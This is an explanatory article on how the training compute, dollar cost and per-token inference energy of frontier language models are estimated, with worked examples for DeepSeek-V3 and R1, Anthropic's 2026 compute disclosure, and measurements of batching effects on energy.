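# Compute and energy efficiency of frontier language models, and its effect on who leads AI development

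## Where language models use compute and energy

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build one by running calculations on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the finished model needs more calculations every time someone asks it a question. Both stages use electricity and computing power, which the industry calls "compute". According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 news article in Transformer, AI progress for most of the past half-decade came from using ever more compute, which favored the developers who could afford the most chips.

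Gains in efficiency could weaken the advantage of having more compute, because a developer with less might still build a comparable model. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10^24 to train DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability that Epoch AI derives from many standard tests, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, a difference well inside the margin of error. DeepSeek seems to have matched Grok 4 five months later with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Epoch AI marks its Grok 4 figure as speculative, and the publication Transformer cites other estimates nearer 10^26, but even by those estimates Grok 4 used more than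 twenty times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2.

Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with a much lower figure for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

Richer developers have not necessarily lost a lasting advantage, because they can also adopt the cheaper methods and apply them to more chips. Much depends on which cost fell, since a model has several costs over its life.

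### The stages of a model's life

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns its input into a prediction. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. To process a token, a chip performs multiplications and additions using those parameters. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Transformer reports, based on leaked data, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

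Training begins with pretraining, in which a model whose parameters start close to random learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned much of the grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning in the text, because all of these help with prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the result as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

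The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs. An automatic check or a second model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more common. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored reliably more than it needs additional text, and it uses much of its compute to generate the attempts. OpenAI cautions that newer methods can blur the line between the two training stages.

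After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and using the model to produce answers is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, but a popular model produces billions of answers.

Developers pay for training once but for inference with every answer, and this difference matters a good deal for competition. If training costs *F* dollars, each answer costs *c* dollars, and the model gives *N* answers, the average cost of an answer is *F*/*N* + *c*. With invented figures of $30 million for training and one cent per answer, the average cost at one billion answers is four cents, three of them for training. At ten billion answers, the average falls to 1.3 cents, and training accounts for less than a quarter of it. Cheaper training therefore helps small developers with few users most, while companies with very many users gain more from cheaper inference.

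Developers also use compute for experiments that test training recipes on a smaller scale before a long run, and no single model's training total includes these. All these uses compete for the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. One estimate in the same article puts inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute, so a run of that size would have left little for experiments.

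### Scaling and its diminishing returns

Scaling means using more operations in training to get a better model. Developers measure the improvement with the pretraining loss, which expresses how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

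OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the recent models give it 45% or more. These improvements look small, given that they separate the first ChatGPT from models that do advanced mathematics.

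Each equal reduction in loss takes a multiple of the compute that the previous one took. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as many operations lower the loss by 0.05. If a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.00, then reaching 0.95 takes 10^25 FLOP, 0.90 takes 10^26, and 0.85 takes 10^27. For years, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. By You's calculation, a hundredfold increase every two years would need ten times more computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic.

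Smaller reductions in loss do not necessarily bring smaller gains in ability. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Mint's *Explained* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach this floor. Pachocki also concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss is a good way to forecast how strong a pretrained model will be relative to others, but a poor way to forecast what it will be able to do.

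Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining, which is now a great deal. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. The extra ability came from reinforcement learning and from letting the models reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, reached a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This may be partly a measurement problem, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period and has little held-out text to test on, but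 the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 is too big for that to explain.

For a time, reinforcement learning improved models more per unit of compute than pretraining did. Developers had put little compute into it, and the early gains were large. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Transformer's article argued that pretraining had only paused while companies built larger data centers and used up the easy gains elsewhere, despite headlines that scaling was dead. Later evidence mostly supports this. OpenAI's loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, with what Mowshowitz calls a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that improvements increasingly come after initial training, though more compute in initial training still helps.

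Better algorithms and cleaner data also lower a model's loss, so a lower loss does not prove that a developer used a larger training run. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train. He credits much of the recent progress to algorithms, but adds that compute remains an important foundation for the research itself.

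### Four meanings of efficiency

People use "efficiency" for at least four different quantities, and arguments about cheap models often slide from one to another.

*Operations per unit of ability* is the number of FLOP that a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Algorithmic efficiency rises as this number falls. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes such gains to better algorithms, data and training techniques, and common estimates put them at several-fold a year. Measuring them requires a fixed standard of ability, which is difficult because models soon reach top marks on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on one numerical scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

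*Dollars per operation* depends on what chips cost to buy or rent and how fully their owner uses them. *Joules per operation* is the electricity the chips use for each arithmetic step; a joule is one watt for one second. Newer chips usually improve both, but a buyer can trade one for the other, for instance by renting older, less efficient chips at a discount.

Users care about *dollars per finished task*, which depends on the price of a token, how many tokens the model uses, and how often it fails. The Decoder, a news site, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $30 per million output tokens, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 87 cents. Counting only output tokens, DeepSeek's model would have to use about 34 times as many to lose its price advantage. Failed attempts and the time people spend correcting mistakes would reduce that advantage sooner.

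A developer's efficiency can vary widely depending on the measure. In an invented example, a new developer finds a better training method and rents older chips, which are cheap but draw more power. Its model is as capable as an established rival's, and its tokens sell for half the price, $5 per million instead of $10. But the new model needs 400,000 tokens for a job that the rival's model finishes in 100,000, so the job costs $2 instead of $1.

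| | Established model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to reach the ability | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | three times better |
| Dollars per 10^18 operations | $1.00 | $0.50 | twice as good |
| Joules per 10^12 operations | 1 | 2 | twice as bad |
| Dollars per finished task | $1.00 | $2.00 | twice as bad |

The cost of training falls from $9 million to $1.5 million, so a headline could accurately report that the model was built for a sixth of the cost. The electricity used for training falls by only about a third, from 2,500 megawatt-hours to about 1,700, and the customer pays twice as much.

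Real models also differ in this way. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking stayed much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved, so the differences came from the models' behavior rather than the difficulty of the problems. Spending more on tokens didn't help much either. When one model tried the same problem several times, its accuracy leveled off at a moderate cost, and the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often.

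The systems in that study were agents, meaning models that work through a task in many rounds, using tools such as a file editor and seeing the results. Agents are expensive because the model processes the whole history of the task again in each round. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the history is only 100,000 tokens long after 50 rounds, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but Bai and colleagues found that input still dominated the cost. Their agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

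### The position in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and both have since released newer versions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail by some months. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber ability in October. A British government institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Agents have also changed what people use the models for. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that agents consume roughly five times as many tokens as human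 users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Much of the agents' usage is cheap repeated input, so the ratio overstates the difference in cost. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

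## How the compute and cost of a training run are counted

Few developers publish how much compute a training run took, so most of the figures in public debate are outsiders' estimates. One method of estimating adds up the arithmetic that training required, and the other works out how much the chips could have done in the time they ran. DeepSeek disclosed enough about DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model it released in December 2024, for anyone to use both methods and compare the results.

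### Counting from the model

For pretraining, the arithmetic comes close to

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The factor of 6 comes from the two passes a chip makes over every token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, so each parameter requires two operations. In the backward pass, the chip works out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error, which takes about four more. Only the active parameters, those used for a given token, count. DeepSeek-V3 has fewer active parameters than total parameters because it is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into separate blocks (the experts) and uses only a few of them for any one token.

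DeepSeek gives the inputs in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024): 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The estimate is then

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Anyone who put in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a figure eighteen times too high.

The formula slightly understates the total because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Epoch AI calculates that when DeepSeek-V3 writes text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the figure is about 50,000. Training avoids most of this extra arithmetic because the chips process a long stretch of text at once and can rearrange the calculation.

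Outsiders can check the parameter count of an open-weight model from its configuration file, which has to be released for others to run the model. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-V3's configuration to calculate that its experts contain about 653 billion parameters, which fits the stated total. The released files don't show the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to rely on the developer for that figure, and many developers don't publish it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes a table of training efforts that gives no token count for OpenAI's gpt-oss or the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, although both companies released the parameters. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number.

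Analysts who don't know how many tokens a model was trained on can estimate the number with the Chinchilla rule of thumb, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022. Under this rule, a fixed compute budget is best used by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the rule to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million hours of chip time, all close to DeepSeek's own figures. The match is partly luck, because the DeepMind researchers studied models that use every parameter for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion for each token. Applied to those 37 billion active parameters, the rule gives 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the real number.

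### Counting from the hardware

When the chips and the running time are public, the estimate is

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the chip maker's specifications, and utilization is the share of that peak that goes into training arithmetic. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. With a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed

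2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10^15 ≈ 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model-based count was 3.3 × 10^24, so utilization was about 23%.

That percentage is based on the H800's peak speed in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits and that DeepSeek used for much of its arithmetic. Chips like the H800 process eight-bit numbers about twice as fast as numbers in the more precise sixteen-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Against the H800's sixteen-bit peak, the same run would show a utilization of about 46%. Epoch AI also assumed the slower version of the H800. The faster version has an eight-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which would put utilization near 17%. FLOP totals also count eight-bit and sixteen-bit operations alike, even though a sixteen-bit operation takes about twice as much chip time.

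Dividing a run's operations by its chip time measures efficiency without having to choose a peak speed for the chip. Each of DeepSeek's chips did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 15 trillion tokens and six million chip-hours on Nvidia H200s for Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model that uses all its 70 billion parameters for every token. That works out to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.9 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second. DeepSeek got about a sixth more work out of each chip, even though its chips were weaker and its model design is harder to train. Eight-bit arithmetic probably helped.

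Epoch AI's author still found 23% unimpressive and wrote that the real mystery was why the run had cost so much. The main reason is the traffic between chips. Because the experts are on different chips, the cluster has to send 7,168 numbers for every token to each of eight experts, at each of 58 layers. At two bytes per number, this adds up to about 10^20 bytes over the run, which would take more than eleven days on the cluster's ordinary network. With the return traffic and the backward pass, it would take several times as long, more than the length of the whole run. DeepSeek avoided the worst of this delay by sending data while the chips were computing and by keeping experts that often work together on neighboring chips.

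Outsiders can look up a chip's peak speed, and they sometimes learn from company statements or leaks how many chips a run used and how long it lasted. They almost always have to guess the utilization, which strongly affects the estimate. For example, training OpenAI's gpt-oss took 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, which have a sixteen-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. That comes to about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 10% utilization and 3 × 10^24 at 40%.

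### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded runs

Pretraining is the easy part to count, because the model reads a fixed body of text, mostly once. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, so an outsider needs to know how many attempts it made and how long they were. Epoch AI tried to work this out for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3 and released in January 2025. In each training step, the model makes many attempts at every question in a batch. DeepSeek's charts implied about 8,000 steps and an average attempt of about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not stated the number of questions per step or attempts per question, so Epoch AI's author borrowed 1,024 and 64 from the company's earlier work:

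8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens.

Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter instead of six, because generating text with DeepSeek-V3 requires extra attention arithmetic. The total is about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the pretraining compute. If DeepSeek had used 512 questions per step, the total would be half that.

Chip time is simpler to report. *Buy versus Build an LLM* says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used 512 H800 chips for three weeks in the reinforcement learning stage of its MiniMax-M1 model. The paper's table lists 258,048 GPU-hours, which is exactly 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours. MiniMax therefore reserved about a tenth as much chip time as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took, but the GPU-hours reveal little about how busy the chips were.

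Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating text that teaches the model little. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh describes the method as generating synthetic data, in which a developer uses a great deal of compute to search for good answers and then trains the model to predict them. The model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task. A count of the tokens in the resulting training data would miss most of that compute.

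Developers also train models on text written by other models, which makes it unclear whose compute to count. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 series to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, but its cost table leaves out the cost of producing them. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis say they believe some of DeepSeek's data also came from OpenAI's models, which would mean that OpenAI's compute contributed to the result. A related problem arises when a developer trains an existing model further and releases it as a new version, because an estimator could count only the added operations or all operations since the start.

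Training compute normally covers only the operations behind the finished model, so a developer that failed four times and one that succeeded at once can report the same total. Outsiders may never hear of the failed runs. Dwarkesh's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* passes on an account of an early failure in GPT-4's training. The software was adding many small numbers in FP16, a format in which a total built by repeatedly adding 1 gets stuck at 2,048 because each result rounds back down, so a sum of ten thousand ones would come out about five times too small. Dwarkesh's contact expected new kinds of failure at each larger scale. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so, unusually, that run had no discarded work to leave out of the count.

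### Anthropic's disclosure

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported that McCandlish then clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

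In a statement from early 2025 that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of its new releases were still below 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier, without slowing its research, even if it never used more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

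In its disclosure, Anthropic did not list the models under the line or give a total for any of them. It did not state a number format, which matters because 10^26 eight-bit operations take about half the chip time of 10^26 sixteen-bit ones. It also did not explain how it counts a model built by further training an earlier one. The statement covers only "most" models, so the exceptions could include the most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, wrote in reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest released models, the Mythos and Fable families, having used more. The statement does not cover unreleased models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

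Nesov also revised an earlier estimate of his own. He had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he thought 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. He cut the parameters by less than a third and halved the tokens per parameter, but the FLOP estimate fell by about three-quarters. The parameter count enters the calculation twice, once directly and once through the number of tokens, so an error in it has a larger effect on the result.

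Public databases of training compute contain many figures of this kind. Their maintainers now have an upper limit that applies to most of the entries for Anthropic's 2026 models, but they do not know which ones. They can lower their estimates or widen the error ranges, but they cannot correct any single entry with confidence. Errors in these databases also distort measures of algorithmic efficiency. If a model used a quarter of the compute on record, researchers have underrated its developer's efficiency fourfold. Anthropic's figures may be a poor guide to other developers, however. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he cannot see their data. He also pointed out that lawmakers who rely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may miss some strong models.

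### From compute to dollars

Multiplying chip time by an hourly price turns compute into money. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V3 with an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
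| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Headlines in January 2025 rounded this total to $6 million. The total is what the same chip time would have cost on the rental market. DeepSeek never paid such a bill, because it mostly runs its own data centers. The total also depends heavily on the assumed rental price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* gives $2.9 million for almost the same number of GPU-hours, because its assumptions imply a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

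In the paragraph below its cost table, DeepSeek explains that the total covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes.

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of the run. Epoch AI's author found this implausible because the reported chip time is consistent with calculations for a model of that size and, if anything, high. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and does markedly worse on tests, but that isn't evidence against DeepSeek's figure, because Llama lacked many of the techniques that reduced DeepSeek-V3's compute use.

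Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made a different objection. They accept that the sum describes the final run, but call the headline wrong because it presents part of the cost as the total. They estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, in servers that cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The two companies use these chips for financial trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training. Developing just one of DeepSeek-V3's techniques, multi-head latent attention, took a team several months.

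Both figures can be right. DeepSeek's figure is the cost of repeating the run on rented chips for someone who already has the method. SemiAnalysis's figure is the cost of owning enough chips to develop such a method and run a company around it. If, for illustration, the $1.6 billion and the $944 million both cover four years and all 50,000 chips are always busy, the fleet would supply about 1.75 billion GPU-hours for $2.54 billion, or about $1.45 an hour. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's chip time would cost about $4 million, close to DeepSeek's own figure, and the fleet could supply the hours for the run in under two and a half days. If the chips were idle half the time, the run's chip time would cost about $8 million.

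The cost of DeepSeek-R1 was also disputed. DeepSeek's original paper gave no compute figure, and Patel and colleagues thought the company left it out deliberately, because it would show that the company had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI estimated from its operation count that the training added on top of DeepSeek-V3 cost about $1 million. As a check, it calculated that generating two trillion tokens would have cost about $2.2 million at DeepSeek's full price and about $600,000 at its discounted price. DeepSeek later reported a cost of about $294,000, using 512 H800 chips, in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. At $2 an hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

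DeepSeek's figure for R1's final training is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate, but that estimate was reasonably close for a calculation that relied on two numbers from other sources. The comparison also counts against the suspicion that this training cost much more than DeepSeek disclosed. The final runs of V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million together, excluding the research behind them.

### How developers divide their compute

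Few companies reveal what share of their compute goes to final training runs, but the evidence suggests it is small. Patel and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train while Anthropic was raising billions from investors, and they attribute the difference to experiments, data and staff. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. It also estimated that most of the research compute went to experiments and other work rather than the final runs of released models.

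Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report three things, one of which is compute allocation. Anthropic found that 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Where AI agents directed the research, the share was 12%. These figures don't show how compute was divided between final training runs and experiments.

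Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had computing power equal to fewer than four million H100 chips at the end of 2025. By a rough calculation, a company with one million H100s, each doing 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second (a little less than DeepSeek achieved), could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than four days if it used all of them. Real companies cannot run all their chips as one machine, because the chips are in different places, but ten such runs would use only about a tenth of the year's capacity. If most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, a company of that size would have most of its chips free for serving users, generating data and testing ideas.

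Experiments are also where much of the improvement comes from. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labor here includes work that AI does. In this model, a developer that doubles its research compute with the same staff speeds up its progress by about 37%. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli took the equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, but argues that his own main conclusion does not depend on it. He finds that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

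Disputes over what a model cost usually come from comparing figures that belong in different rows of the following table.

| Definition | What it includes | Figure for DeepSeek | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Chip time for the released model, at a rental price | $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3; about $0.3 million more for R1 | What would it cost to repeat the run with a known recipe? |
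| Full development | The final run plus experiments, failed runs, data and the research team | Not public | What did it cost to find the recipe? |
| Owned hardware | Buying and operating all the chips, whatever their use | About $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operation, as Patel and colleagues estimate | How much must a developer invest in chips to work this way? |
| Whole company | Everything above plus serving users, other staff and overheads | Not public | How much money does the business need? |

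## How the energy of an answer is measured

Chip time determines how much electricity a model uses, as well as how much it costs to run. For a model that is answering users, three numbers give the energy:

energy per token = server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second.

Energy per token is server power multiplied by power usage effectiveness (PUE) and divided by tokens per second. Server power is the electricity one server draws while running, and an AI server typically holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. PUE is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the part that reaches its computers, so multiplying by it adds cooling and other overheads. Tokens per second is the server's total output across all its users. The result is in joules per token, and 3,600 joules make one watt-hour (Wh).

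Suppose, for illustration, that a server draws 10 kW in a data center with a PUE of 1.1 and produces 20,000 tokens a second:

10,000 W × 1.1 ÷ 20,000 tokens per second = 0.55 joules per token.

At 0.55 joules per token, an answer of 500 tokens takes 275 joules, or about 0.08 Wh, and a million tokens take about 0.15 kWh. At 20 cents per kWh, the electricity for a million tokens costs about three cents, while a million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap model, sell for 87 cents. Chips cost providers far more than power does. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared four systems at the same output and found that the chips cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000, while their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year.

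### Why a busy server uses less energy per token

Power and PUE vary much less than speed does. The same server can produce ten times as many tokens per second when it handles many requests at once, a technique called batching. To write one token for one user, the chips have to fetch all the active parameters from memory. If 200 users are waiting, the chips can fetch each parameter once and use it for up to 200 tokens, one per user. Modern serving software refills the batch by starting a new request whenever an old one finishes.

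Yang and Armour measured how request load affects energy use on a server with eight H100 chips. They ran seven set-ups of open-weight models, first with a long queue of requests and then with one request at a time. In the second case, the server produced about an eleventh as many tokens per second, but its chips drew only a third less power. Each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, and 18.5 times as much in the worst case.

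A provider with many users can keep its batches full, so it uses less energy per answer than a small company running the same open-weight model for a few employees. Companies that use the same model can therefore have different running costs.

Memory limits how large a batch can grow, however. For every request, the server stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far, called the KV cache, and long texts fill the memory. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that handling 16 requests together instead of one cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 with 512-token prompts, but only by a factor of 1.17 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. The answers were just ten tokens long, so with the longer prompts most of the energy probably went into reading the prompt, which a chip can do efficiently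 even for a single user.

Energy per token also rises as an answer gets longer. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, the last tokens of an answer took two to five times as much energy as the early ones. By then, the server could fit only a fifth to a third as many requests into memory, but its chips drew almost as much power.

### Three ways to get a figure

The formula needs a server's power and speed, but few outsiders know either for the most widely used models. Researchers have therefore taken three approaches.

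The most direct method is to run an open-weight model on a known machine and read the power sensors. Yang and Armour did this with 86 models on six kinds of hardware, from a consumer graphics card to an eight-chip server. They gave the models seven standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, kept a queue of requests waiting, and discarded the readings from the start and end of each run. Some models could run with or without lengthy reasoning, which made 134 set-ups in all.

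Models of similar ability differed greatly in energy use. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning switched on scored an average of 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh for a typical run through one test. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Counting tokens would not reliably have shown such differences, because in 18 to 24% of comparisons between two set-ups, the one that wrote fewer tokens used more energy.

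Metering cannot cover closed models. Even *From Prompts to Power* (2025), with 155 models and more than 32,500 measurements, includes only models that the researchers could run themselves. Many metering studies also read only the GPUs' sensors, as Yang and Armour did in their main results, and so miss the energy used by the rest of the server. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a server whose two GPUs ran a coding agent drew 1,406 watts, of which the GPUs accounted for 785, so a GPU-only reading would have missed 44% of the energy.

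*Estimating from speed and assumed hardware* extends the formula to models that nobody outside the company can run. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025, all Microsoft employees) uses the speeds of large open models in published Nvidia benchmarks as stand-ins for those of commercial models. It assumes that an eight-H100 server draws about 70% of its 10.2 kW maximum and that PUE lies between about 1.05 and 1.40. It simulates 10,000 queries with answers of different lengths, typically 300 tokens. For models with over 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. These values imply a speed of about 2,000 tokens a second for the whole server. The illustration above uses a speed ten times higher, which suits a newer server or a smaller model.

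Oviedo and colleagues also showed that an estimate can be far too high if it ignores batching. A benchmark that sends requests one at a time implies about 1 Wh per answer for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, after a correction for number format, while one that fills the batch gives 0.04 Wh. They concluded that figures from unrealistic set-ups overstate the energy use of commercial services by 4 to 20 times.

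Analysts who time a closed model from outside face a similar problem, because they see only their own share of the server's output. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second from the 10 kW server. If 100 users share it, it produces 5,000 tokens a second at 2.2 joules each. If 400 users share it, each token takes 0.55 joules, but each user still sees the same speed.

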